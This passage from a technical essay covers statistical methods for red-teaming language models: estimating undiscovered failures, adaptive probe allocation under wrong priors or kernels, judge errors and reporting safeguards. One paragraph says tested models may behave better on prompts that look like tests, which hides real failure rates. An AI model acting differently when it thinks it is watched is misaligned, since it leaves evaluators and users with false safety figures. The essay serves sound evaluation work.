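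They then trained a statistical model to predict which prompts had hidden failures, using only the results of the first five tries and features of the prompt, including its embedding. They scored each prompt with a model trained only on prompts with other intents, so that near-copies couldn't inform the prediction. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth had hidden failures, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed. Retesting only the top-ranked tenth would find 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that the 40.8% figure, like an attack success rate, describes only the selected prompts.

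A much simpler rule, which ranks each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well as the trained model. It found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the trained model. This supports the assumption behind most surrogates that failures cluster among similar prompts, at least within one benchmark. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

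The number of hidden failures also depends heavily on the judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 tries, which is close to the 16% found for Qwen. Gemma's figure was 3.8%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of Gemma's acceptable responses. Still, a team should have a person check any hidden failure that appears only once in 150 tries.

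### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

These methods all concern failures that a team can already recognize. A team may also want to estimate the share of use exposed to kinds of failure that nobody has found, and it can do this from random draws without knowing what those failures are.

Suppose the team draws n conversations at random from real use and sorts the failures into kinds. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random conversation contains a failure of kind i. The team misses this kind entirely with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of use exposed to unseen kinds is the sum of

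pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

over all kinds. The team can't calculate this sum because it doesn't know the pᵢ. But it can count s, the number of kinds seen exactly once. Any of the n conversations could be the one that shows kind i, so the expected value of s is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the expected unseen share after n − 1 draws. One more draw makes little difference in a large sample, so s/n estimates the unseen share. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

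We can also see this more intuitively by setting one conversation aside at random. It shows a kind of failure missing from the rest only if that kind occurred once, which is true of s of the n conversations.

In a random sample of 10,000 conversations with the invented assistant, 38 are failures. Four kinds of failure occur 20, eight, five and two times, and three more occur once each. The three kinds seen once give an estimate that 3/10,000, or 0.03%, of all conversations end in a kind of failure the team hasn't seen. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, that is about 300 a day. Because the estimate is based on only three kinds, the true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate.

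The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. It is zero if all 38 count as one kind, and 0.38%, the whole failure rate, if each counts as a separate kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found a similar effect with wearable motion sensors. Sorting recordings by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, as well as by activity, raised the number of categories from 14 to 78. With the same data, a larger share of use then fell into categories with too few examples. A red team should therefore decide what counts as one kind of failure before it looks at the results.

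### A bound that holds on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose s/n as a guide to releasing software. Their n is the number of reports from test users, and their s is the number of defects reported exactly once. They argue that the estimate errs on the safe side because it treats every defect seen once as evidence of unseen ones, even though some are common defects that happened to appear once.

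This is true only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and compared s/n with the true unseen share.

| Reports | Average s/n | Average true unseen share | Samples where s/n was at least the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was too low in almost half of the samples. With 100 reports, it held in 89% of them, but almost always because the users had already met all 20 defects, so the true share was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other samples, about 11%, at least one defect with a 5% share of encounters remained, and s/n could match that share only if five or more defects had appeared exactly once. That almost never happens in 100 reports, so the bound failed in nearly every sample where a defect was left to find. A red team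 deciding on a release would need to add a margin for sampling error, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention as an option for developers.

Every report in the simulation contains a defect, but a red team must count conversations without failures in n to estimate a share of all use. In the earlier example, dividing by the 38 failures instead of the 10,000 conversations would give 8%, the share of failures that belong to unseen kinds. The estimate also applies only to the model as tested. Retraining a model to fix one failure can change its other responses, so the team needs a new sample afterward.

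### Why the estimate fails on a directed search

The derivation requires each kind of failure to have the same probability on every draw, equal to its frequency in real use. A directed search violates both conditions and can make the estimate too high or too low. A MAP-Elites archive that keeps one prompt per cell contains each kind once, so s/n would be 100% no matter how thorough the search was. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rule out public bug lists for the same reason, as most defects appear there once regardless of how many users encountered them. Conversely, a search that keeps returning to a successful attack may collect 500 variations of one jailbreak and nothing else, which would make s/n zero.

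Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to expose errors. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species and uses the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal one. It assumes that the probability of generating each species stays roughly constant during testing. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and alter them to make new inputs, much as Rainbow Teaming alters prompts from its archive.

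Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts, because the chance of reaching a particular error rises as the search learns. A tester who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to continue orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Böhme and colleagues proposed estimators that account for this adaptation, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that the same bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

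Even if a fuzzer never adapts, its results give the chance that the next generated input will reveal something new. That is the wrong measure for a release decision, because users don't write inputs the way a generator does. The same applies to a language model that writes random test prompts.

A red team can still combine a directed search with random draws if it keeps the two sets of results separate. Suppose it finishes an archive of known kinds of failure before drawing the 10,000 conversations. The share of those conversations with a failure missing from the archive is an unbiased estimate of the share of all use with failures the search missed. The team can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to the kinds that occur once in the sample and are missing from the archive. If the archive contains two of the three kinds that occurred once, the estimated share of use with failures that neither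 method has found falls from 0.03% to 0.01%.

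## When the surrogate model or the prior is wrong

A team that keeps its random draws separate from its directed search must still decide how much to trust the model that directs the search. Statisticians call a mismatch between a model and reality misspecification, and Rainforth and colleagues regard it as inevitable in any Bayesian analysis. Misspecification does more damage when the model used for the analysis also chooses the probes, because the model's errors then affect which results the team sees.

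Their extreme example is a straight-line model. Suppose a team assumes that the failure rate changes steadily with how indirectly a prompt makes its request, on a scale x from 0 to 1. The variance of the estimated slope is

σ²/[(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²],

where σ² is the noise variance and x̄ is the average of the x values. This is smallest with half the probes at 0 and half at 1. A rule that maximizes information about the line will therefore send every probe to one of the two ends, whatever the prior.

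Suppose the true failure rate is 1% at both ends but climbs steadily to 30% in the middle. After 500 probes at each end, the team will report a rate of about 1% everywhere, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points at the midpoint. A straight line can pass through any two averages, so results from the two ends can't show that the line is wrong. Fifty probes spread evenly along the scale would have produced about eight failures, but the line predicts at most one.

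The small standard error is misleading because it reflects only uncertainty about which line is right, not the possibility that no line is. A colleague can safely reanalyze the same results later with a better model, since a correct Bayesian analysis doesn't depend on why the team chose its probes. But the results include no data from the middle of the scale. Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive designs occasionally get stuck on similar queries in this way, and say that researchers have done little to work out exactly how such failures arise.

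A red team's errors can come from the prior, the kernel that links prompts, the way the team drew its regions, or the results themselves.

### A confident prior

In the three-region example, the team had never probed region C, which accounts for 0.5% of use, and gave its failure rate a uniform prior. Suppose the team instead starts with Beta(1, 99), perhaps because an earlier model did well there. This prior has a mean of 1% and is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 98 clean probes. If C's true failure rate is 20%, the prior is badly wrong, because it gives a rate of 20% or more only about one chance in four billion.

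| Region C | Prior Beta(1, 1) | Prior Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 50% | 1% |
| Information gain about C's own rate, in nats | 0.193 | 0.004 |
| Expected fall in the variance of the overall rate, in millionths | 0.7 | 0.00002 |
| Probes of A and B before C's first, if the target is each region's rate | 0 | about 110 |
| Probes of A and B before C's first, if the target is the overall rate | 76 | about 33,000 |

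The last two rows assume that the posterior means for A and B stay at 2% and 20%. With the overall rate as the target, a probe of C is worth about 29,000 times less than before. Most of this drop occurs because the term (a + b + 1)² in the formula for the expected fall in variance rises from 9 to 10,201. Region A receives about 25,500 probes and B about 7,700 before C gets one.

Even then, the estimate for C recovers slowly. Neyman allocation would assign C 12 of 1,000 probes, which should produce 2.4 failures on average. The expected posterior mean is then (1 + 2.4)/(100 + 12), or about 3%. It takes 90 probes in C to raise that mean to 10% and 280 to raise it to 15%.

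This error is minor for the overall rate. The prior understates C's contribution by 0.5% of 19 points, or 0.095 points, and the standard deviation of the overall estimate doesn't fall that low until the team has sent roughly those 33,000 probes. The error is serious if the team also reads C's own rate from the surrogate model, which would give 1% with a standard deviation of 1 point when the true rate is 20%.

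### A kernel that links unlike prompts

A kernel can create the same false confidence even if nobody chose a confident prior. Suppose a surrogate predicts that the model fails on 20% of medical questions in both English and Swahili, with a standard deviation of 20 points for each rate. Its kernel sets the correlation between the two rates at 0.95 because translations have similar embeddings. The team then probes in English until it knows the English failure rate is 1%.

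The surrogate's estimate for Swahili falls to 0.2 + 0.95 × (0.01 − 0.2), or about 2%, and its standard deviation falls to 6 percentage points, without any Swahili probes. If Swahili questions fail 20% of the time, the true rate is almost three standard deviations above the estimate. A rule that favors uncertain prompts will also pass over Swahili, because its variance has fallen by nine tenths. With a fixed kernel and fixed noise, a surprising Swahili failure would raise the estimate but reduce the variance further, so it would not make the rule more likely to choose Swahili again.

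ProEval builds its kernel from earlier models' records, so it goes wrong when those models fail on different prompts from the new one, a problem called negative transfer. Huang and colleagues measured it by varying which earlier model they paired with each of four target models when building the prior. Errors were below 1 point when Gemma-3-27B was the source for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and vice versa. With Gemma-3-12B as the source, errors exceeded 10 points, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 3 Pro they exceeded 7. Random sampling had an average error of 6.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash across the nine benchmarks, so a team with an unsuitable source would probably do better to ignore it. The large errors with Gemini 3 Pro as the source also suggest that models from the same developer don't necessarily make similar mistakes.

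Huang and colleagues say that unsuitable sources can increase the error by up to 100 times. That ratio depends on the best pairing as much as the worst. If an error of about 10 points is 100 times the smallest error, the smallest was about a tenth of a point, which probably took some luck with so few yes-or-no results. The increase from under 1 point to more than 10 is a better measure of the risk of using unsuitable sources.

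ProEval guards against a wrong prior by filtering the models it uses to build one. It condenses each model's record on other benchmarks into a few numbers, sorts the models into clusters and uses only those in the new model's cluster. If the cluster has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. But the filter needs the new model's results on other benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on a model with no record at all, they used every available source without filtering, even though a team would know least in that case about which sources to trust.

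Sources that look unsuitable can still help. In a preliminary test, records from safety ratings of chats cut the error on safety ratings of images from 11.1 to 5.5 points. Sources that once worked can also stop working. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the success of a fixed ranking based on past results fell from 77% to 19% when conditions changed.

### Regions that mix safe and unsafe prompts

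The Beta update for a region assumes that every probe is an independent draw from that region. This assumption holds if the team picks prompts at random from the region, even when some kinds of prompt there are much safer than others. It fails when the probes come in batches of similar prompts, such as 50 variations on one template.

Suppose a region's average failure rate is m, and the rates of its templates follow a Beta(κm, κ(1 − m)) distribution, where a smaller κ means that templates differ more. The number of failures in n probes from one template then has variance

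nm(1 − m)[1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)].

Without the bracket, this is the variance for independent probes. If κ is 9, the bracket equals 5.9 for a batch of 50, so the batch gives only as much information about the region's average as 8.5 independent probes would, but the Beta update counts all 50 as independent. At this κ, no batch of any size can give more information about the average than ten independent probes.

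In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) simulated a closely parallel case, an A/B test that compares two versions of something by counting successes. The experimenter assumed that each version had one fixed success rate, but the simulated rate behind each count varied around that value, as failure rates do between templates. The standard posteriors were severely overconfident, and their intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have.

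Adaptive choice can also lead a team to leave a region before finding which prompts in it fail most. Suppose 5% of a region's prompts always fail and the rest never do. A thousand random probes will estimate the 5% average well, and the expected gain from one more will be close to zero. A team looking for the worst region would then record a rate of 5% and move on, even though the region contains a group of prompts that always fail.

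### Results that are themselves wrong

A faulty judge can mislead the team however many probes it sends, whereas the first three faults would show up with enough well-chosen probes. Suppose the judge handles region C's language poorly and catches only 30% of real failures there. C's failure rate of 20% will look like 6%, and more probes will only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. The error also makes results in C seem less variable, so Neyman allocation assigns C seven of 1,000 probes instead of 12. A judge that wrongly flags acceptable responses draws unnecessary probes to a region.

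The tested model can also distort the results by behaving better when a prompt looks like a test. If it recognizes a fraction s of the probes as tests and never fails on those, a true failure rate of p will look like (1 − s)p. With s at 90%, a rate of 20% would look like 2%. Some recent models remark during evaluations that a prompt may be part of a test. Because of these remarks, a team can't assume that s is zero, but their rate is not an estimate of s, since a model can recognize a possible test and still behave as usual.

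Test recognition matters more for adaptive choice if it varies between regions. Elaborate attack prompts probably look more like tests than everyday questions do. If so, a surrogate would underestimate failure rates in regions full of elaborate attacks, and an adaptive rule would allocate its probes using those estimates.

Most evidence on how faulty results affect adaptive design comes from work outside language models. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) simulated a search for two hidden objects in which the strength of their signals was measured at chosen points. The standard information-gain rule concentrated measurements around both objects when the measurements were sound, but it explored poorly and failed to locate the objects when some were corrupted.

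### How much a slightly wrong prior costs

Small errors in a prior need not cost much. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied Thompson sampling, which acts on rates drawn at random from the posterior. Each of H choices earns an average reward between 0 and 1, and a red team could count each failure found as a reward of 1. Using a wrong prior instead of the right one lowers the expected total reward by at most

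2H²ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. H appears squared for two reasons. The probability that the wrong prior has changed the course of the search grows by at most 2ε with each choice, reaching 2Hε, and a changed search can lose up to H in reward. The researchers also constructed priors that lose about H²ε/2, so a general guarantee can't be much stronger.

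The guarantee covers only tiny errors. A team can't lose more than H in total, so the bound is useful only while 2Hε is below 1. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 100) are only 0.0037 apart, yet the bound stops being useful for them after 135 choices. Beta(1, 99) and the uniform prior are 0.94 apart, so the bound isn't useful for them even for one choice. The bound also applies to reward, not the accuracy of an estimate. It doesn't cover rules that always take the top-scoring probe, because a tiny change in the posterior can switch such a rule from one region to another.

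Simchowitz and colleagues point out that over a very long run, a prior only needs to give the truth some small probability. Beta(1, 99) does so for region C, but the team would need a budget of more than 33,000 probes before the correction began.

Some losses from a wrong prior never fade. In one simulation, a learner faced thousands of short tasks, each with ten choices among six options whose rewards were correlated. A version that learned the average rewards from earlier tasks but treated the options as unrelated leveled off well below a version that also learned the correlations. Its prior omitted a real link between the options, which is the reverse of the kernel problem.

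*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a rule that relies only on predictions of the next result can have a loss that keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. The predicted chance of a failure can be one half both in an untouched region and in one the team has measured closely, so it can't show where there is more to learn. A red team would have this problem if it asked a language model for the chance of a failure in each region and chose its probes from the answers alone.

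Cai and colleagues instead have the surrogate generate a sequence of future results and measure how much the sequences differ. They prove that the loss is then bounded by the surrogate's prediction error on existing data. A team can measure that error before it starts, though the measurement is of little use if the new model behaves differently from the old ones.

### Allowing for doubt when choosing probes

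The simplest repair for a confident prior is to admit that it might be wrong. Suppose the team gives Beta(1, 99) a weight of 95% and the uniform prior the other 5%. C's mean failure rate rises only to 3.5%, but its variance becomes about 160 times as large. For any prior with mean m and variance V, one probe reduces the variance of the rate by an average of

V²/[m(1 − m)].

With the overall rate as the target, C now gets its first probe after about 260 others instead of 33,000. Its results also change the estimate more. Three failures in 12 probes raise it to 24%, compared with 3.6% under Beta(1, 99) alone, because that result is about 85 times as likely under the uniform prior. If C really does fail only 1% of the time, the team has only sent it a few probes that would have been slightly more useful elsewhere.

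Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, go further and score each experiment as if a different model were true. Their expected generalized information gain takes the logarithm of

(assumed posterior density of θ)/(assumed prior density of θ)

and averages it over the results and values of θ that the other model would produce. If C's true failure rate is 20%, the first probe there has a generalized gain of

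0.2 ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.99) = 0.43 nats.

The ordinary expected gain is 0.004 nats, so the wrong prior understates the value of this probe by a factor of 100.

Unlike the ordinary measure, the generalized gain can be negative. A negative value means that the experiment is expected to leave the team further from the truth. In the English and Swahili example, the English probes have an expected gain of 1.2 nats about the Swahili rate under the surrogate, but a loss of 3.0 nats when measured at the true Swahili rate of 20%.

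To use this measure, the team has to list the other models that might be true, and the measure doesn't protect against a fault that nobody listed. Catanach and Das derived their formulas for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Their examples were a spring with a damper and a model of an F-16 aircraft, which are very different from prompts and yes-or-no labels.

Their second measure, expected discriminatory information, scores an experiment by how well its results could separate the assumed model from an alternative. In the straight-line example, a probe at the midpoint adds nothing to what the team knows about the slope, but it would score well if the alternative had a peak in the middle. To run it, the team gives up a probe that would have been more useful if the line were right.

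### Discounting the results

Another approach is to trust each result less. Barlas and colleagues replace the usual statistical model of the results with a loss function, and use a learning rate to set how much each result changes the posterior. They choose probes by what they call the Gibbs expected information gain, which measures the gain under this cautious update. Abdulsamad and colleagues imagine a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an opponent then chooses the worst possible reality within a fixed distance of the assumed model. The best update for the experimenter gives each result a weight α between 0 and 1. In a region with a Beta(a, b) prior, r failures in n probes then lead to

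Beta(a + αr, b + α(n − r)).

The simplest version of the Gibbs update gives the same formula, with the learning rate in place of α.

Discounting suits results that come in batches. With α at 0.17, 50 probes count as 8.5, which matches the effective size of the batch from one template. In the simulated A/B test, where rates varied similarly, Abdulsamad and colleagues found these errors, in percentage points.

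| α | Subjects split at random | Split chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard update) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 0.487 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.237 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.115 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.056 | 10.1 | 7.5 |

At the best setting, the method removed about a third of the error, but the split that achieved this may not be safe for a red team. In a related comparison with 100 subjects, every α of 0.147 or less produced a design that gave one of the two versions no subjects. Leaving a version untested worked because the simulation drew the true rates from the experimenter's prior, which made the prior reliable for that version. A red team with a wrong prior for an untested region would get no results from that region to correct it.

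Discounting also makes a confident prior harder to overcome, because it reduces the weight of the results but not of the prior. With α at 0.1, 12 probes of region C move the expected estimate from 1% to 1.2% instead of 3%. In a test with badly placed priors, Barlas and colleagues set the learning rate to 1 because lower rates could slow learning and make predictions worse.

Most red teams can't use their most successful loss function, because it requires results on a continuous scale so that it can give less weight to values far from the predicted ones. With yes-or-no labels, a false alarm looks exactly like a real failure, so a rule that gave less weight to surprising results would also discount the real failures that could correct the prior for C. The simpler version works with yes-or-no labels but is less reliable. In a simulation of drug concentrations with many outliers, its predictions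 got worse as results accumulated, probably because the learning rate was too low for it. In the same simulation, when the assumed model was right, the cautious methods learned more slowly than the standard one.

The team has to choose α or the learning rate before it has any results. Abdulsamad and colleagues compare this to choosing a prior and warn that worst-case designs may be too cautious. Barlas and colleagues say that experimenters still lack a good way to set the learning rate.

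### Representative probes

In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) ask what data would let a wrong model predict well. For each input, they compare the truth, the best prediction the assumed kind of model could make, and the prediction the model makes after learning from the chosen data. Suppose the best possible prediction for a prompt is 5 points too high. If the learned prediction is another 3 points higher, the errors add up and the squared error is 64. If it is 3 points below the best possible one, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is 4. They call data "de-amplifying" when the data push these two errors in opposite directions.

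The average squared error has a proven upper bound proportional to the largest ratio, over all inputs, between an input's frequency in use and its frequency in the chosen data. For a red team, a region's ratio is its share of usage divided by its share of the probes. In the three-region example, the largest ratio is 1 if the probes follow use, 1.2 under Neyman allocation and 2.7 if each region gets a third of the probes. If region C gets no probes, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the error. The proof assumes that every input has some chance of selection, as unbiased weighting also requires.

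Tang and colleagues turned these ideas into a rule that multiplies expected information gain by scores for representativeness and de-amplification. It had the lowest error in all three of their simulations with a wrong model. But in two of them it chose the least representative data of any method, so representativeness can't explain its success there. The rule needs a description of real use and several settings that interact, and the researchers leave how to choose them to later work. Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this rule, tested it on their drug-concentration problem with a wrong model. Its error was so much larger than the other methods' that they left it off the main graph.

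A team can get representative data more simply by setting aside a fixed share of its probes for random selection. Suppose it reserves 100 of 1,000 probes, divides them equally among the three regions and distributes the other 900 by Neyman allocation. Region C then receives 44 probes instead of 12, and the variance of the overall estimate rises by less than 3%.

How the team draws the random share greatly affects how many probes it needs to test C. If it reserves a tenth of its probes and draws them in proportion to use, one in every 2,000 probes overall is a random probe of C, so the team must run 24,000 probes to get 12 of them. If it divides the random share equally among the regions, it gets 12 after 360 probes. Equal division is less practical with 2,000 combinations of language and topic, since 1,000 random probes would reach at most half of them. The team could then divide the random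 share among languages and draw topics at random within each.

### Checking predictions on held-out probes

Random probes can also test the surrogate. The team records the surrogate's prediction for each probe, sends the probe, and compares the result with the prediction before using the result to update anything. The team must choose these probes without using the surrogate, or the check will miss the same places as the search. For example, testing a straight-line surrogate only at its two ends would miss errors in the middle.

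A few results can show that a prior is wrong long before they correct it. If Beta(1, 99) described C well, the chance of two or more failures in 12 probes would be about 1%. With a true failure rate of 20%, it is 73%. Twelve probes will therefore usually reveal the problem, even though they move the expected estimate only to 3%. With 24 probes and a threshold of three failures, the chance of detecting the error rises to 89%, while the chance of a false alarm under an accurate prior stays below 1%.

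Before it sees the results, the team should set the threshold and decide what to do if they cross it. It might fall back on a uniform prior for C, or report C's rate from the random probes alone. Replacing a prior partway through breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but Rainforth and colleagues accept that non-Bayesian updates are sometimes necessary. They also accept that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

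Small errors in rare failure rates take many probes to detect. Suppose the surrogate predicts a rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%. A check that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time needs about 12,000 probes to catch the error nearly nine times in ten. False alarms also add up across regions. A team that checks 2,000 regions at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect about 20 false alarms even if every prediction is right.

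Held-out probes can't reveal a bad judge, because the same judge labels them. The team can check the judge by paying experts to relabel a random sample of responses, including those the judge passed. Held-out probes also can't reveal a model that recognizes tests, because they are tests too. To check for this, the team can compare its predictions with failure rates in real conversations after release, though by then users have already encountered the failures.

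## Who bears the cost of a poor prior

Suppose the developer publishes its results before anyone has tested region C, which accounts for 0.5% of use. The true failure rates are still 2% in A and 20% in B and C, or 3.8% overall. The team has measured A and B well, but its figure for C comes entirely from the Beta(1, 99) prior, so it reports 1% for C and 3.7% overall. Anyone who later checks the overall figure against real use will conclude that the team did its job.

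If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, 5,000 of them are in C. The developer expects 50 of these to fail, but 1,000 do. If failures occur independently, someone in C who has ten conversations has an 89% chance of at least one failure, compared with about 10% at the reported rate.

The figure for C has a standard deviation of 1.0 points with no probes, compared with 1.4 points for A after 98 probes. A reader who sees only the estimates and standard deviations will think C is the better-measured region.

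The error is hard to see in the overall rate only because C is small and the other estimates are good. If twenty regions had C's size, wrong prior and true rate, they would make up 10% of use, and the overall estimate would be 1.9 points too low.

### Wasted probes, wrong releases and unmeasured harm

A poor prior wastes some of the evaluator's probes. If it overstates region C's failure rate, the team sends probes there that would have been more useful elsewhere. The loss can be small. For example, when the team set aside a tenth of its 1,000 probes to divide equally among the regions, about 26 extra probes would have restored the lost precision in its estimate of the overall failure rate.

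A wrong decision about release harms several parties. Suppose the developer will offer the assistant in C only if the failure rate there is below 5%, and the Beta(1, 99) prior leads it to go ahead when it shouldn't. Users get bad responses, the developer later pays for repairs and loses customers' trust, and any outside evaluator who endorsed the release loses credibility.

An overly pessimistic prior can also lead to a wrong decision. If C's true failure rate is 1% but the team starts with Beta(20, 80), its estimate will still be 18% after 12 clean probes, and the developer will keep the assistant out of C. The developer loses some business, and people in C, who are also harmed when the prior is too optimistic, lose a service that would have worked 99% of the time.

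Unmeasured harm falls mainly on the users of the region that nobody probed, and it can continue long after release. C produces 1,000 of the 38,000 daily failures, compared with 18,000 in A and 19,000 in B. If users everywhere are equally likely to complain, a developer that ranks repairs by number of complaints will put C last, even though C's users encounter failures ten times as often as A's. If the complaint form isn't available in C's language, the developer will hear about even fewer of C's failures.

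Severe misuse is an exception because its victims may not be the region's users. An attacker who finds that the assistant's safeguards are weak in C's language can translate a request into that language and use the answer to harm people anywhere. C's usage share then doesn't measure how much harm failures in C can do.

### Quotas, published counts and fixed subgroup measures

Morikawa and colleagues warn that a team that optimizes a single average can give little of its budget to groups with a small share of use, even when those groups matter for fairness or safety. In their simulation, Neyman allocation gives 2.4% of the probes to the smallest region, which has 1% of the prompts and a 35% error rate. That is about two probes from a budget of 100, or 47 from a budget of 2,000. Even with 47 probes, the standard error of the region's estimated error rate is 7 percentage points.

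The researchers chose the 35% themselves, so it isn't evidence that small regions of real models fail more often. A region may be small because it covers a language with little training data, which is a reason to expect more failures, or because it covers a narrow task that the developer carefully tuned the model for. A red team can check this in its own model by comparing random probes from the pooled small regions with random probes from the large ones. It needs about 1,100 probes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%, but fewer than 50 for a difference between 2% and 20%.

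A wrong prior can do more harm in small regions than in large ones, even if the model fails no more often in the small ones, because a small region's prior can remain uncorrected throughout the evaluation.

Morikawa and colleagues recommend three safeguards. The first is a minimum quota of probes for every region. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a team needs 59 random probes without a failure. That quota requires 2,950 probes for fifty languages, but 118,000 for 2,000 combinations of language and topic. The team therefore has to decide which groups get their own quota, and it may miss groups it didn't think to define.

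They also recommend publishing the number of probes in each region along with the uncertainty of the results. For region C, a reader would then see a failure rate of 1% and zero probes, and know that the estimate came from the prior. If the team also publishes the number of failures, readers can combine the results with their own priors.

Their other recommendation is to choose the subgroup measures before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can report only the groups that did well, or only an average. Rosenthal's *Identification Design* (2026) gives an example of how much an accurate average can hide. Some patients in each of two equally large groups receive a treatment. In the first group, nobody recovers with or without it. In the second, 50% of untreated patients recover, compared with 25% of treated patients, so the treatment does harm. But most of the treated patients are in the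 second group and most of the untreated ones are in the first, so the combined recovery rates are 20% with the treatment and 10% without it.

In Rosenthal's model, a policymaker who sees only the combined figures, and guards against the worst case consistent with them, will adopt a treatment they would reject if they saw the data for each group. Combined red-team results can mislead in the same way when two models receive different mixes of prompts.

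Medicine has rules against such selective reporting. Rosenthal notes that a 2007 US law requires researchers to register many clinical trials, including the outcomes they will measure, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. A red team could similarly publish its regions and subgroup measures before sending its first probe.

### Who has to believe the result

These safeguards limit the damage from a poor prior but leave open whose prior should guide the probes. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, argue that the answer depends on whom the experimenter has to convince. They study an experimenter who tests a treatment on N people and then decides whether everyone should receive it. She chooses the experiment that maximizes

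λ × (expected payoff under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff under the least favorable prior in her audience).

The payoff is the success rate of the policy she finally adopts, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own beliefs. If λ is 1, she only needs to convince herself, and randomizing can't raise her expected payoff, because choosing at random among several experiments gives her the average of their expected payoffs, which can't exceed that of the best one.

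Now suppose she faces skeptics with different priors. A fixed experiment assigns each person to either treatment or no treatment, so at least one of these two conditions goes untested on half or more of the people. Suppose it is the treatment. One skeptic may believe that the treatment would help either all of those untreated people or none of them, with equal probability, and that every other outcome is a coin toss.

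Under this prior, treating everyone succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time, and treating nobody succeeds 50% of the time. Someone who knew which rate was true would treat everyone if it was 75% and nobody if it was 25%, and so could expect a success rate of 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. The fixed experiment gives the skeptic no information about which rate is true, so he expects only 50%. A larger experiment of the same kind has the same problem, because it also leaves half of the people untested under one condition.

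If the experimenter assigns people at random, about half of any group will receive the treatment, including the group the skeptic cares about. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss from a randomized experiment shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while the loss from any fixed experiment does not. Randomizing is therefore best when the sample is large and the experimenter gives enough weight to her audience's priors, provided that those priors differ. If the audience all shared one prior, she could combine it with her own and again choose a single best experiment. A fixed experiment is also usually best when the sample is small and she gives most of the weight to her own prior.

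Their model takes the participants as given and randomizes only who receives the treatment, so it applies to red teaming by analogy. Suppose a team has a list of 1,000 prompts and can try only 100 of them. If it picks the 100 by its own judgment and sees no failures, a skeptic can reply that the failures are among the other 900. If it instead draws the 100 at random, it can answer that had 30 or more of the 1,000 prompts been certain to fail, the chance of drawing none of them would have been at most about 4%, whichever prompts they were. The skeptic has to trust that the draw was random, but doesn't have to share the team's beliefs about where the failures are.

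Kallus (2017), in *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments*, reaches a similar conclusion about comparing treatments. If nothing is known about how people's characteristics affect their outcomes, complete randomization has the lowest worst-case variance. An experimenter who instead splits n people into two fixed groups, and tosses a coin only to decide which group gets the treatment, can have a variance n − 1 times as large, or 99 times for 100 people. Kallus admits that the example behind this result looks contrived, but points out that a critic who calls it contrived must already assume something about how real outcomes behave.

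### The reply in favor of informed priors

Supporters of informed priors can accept all of this and still argue that red teams usually know something. Kallus also proves that when the outcomes follow a known parametric form, a design that uses this knowledge approaches the lowest possible variance exponentially fast as the number of people grows. For a red team, a Beta(1, 99) prior is worth 98 clean probes. If it correctly describes the failure rate in each of fifty languages, the team saves 4,900 probes and can use them on kinds of failure that nobody understands yet.

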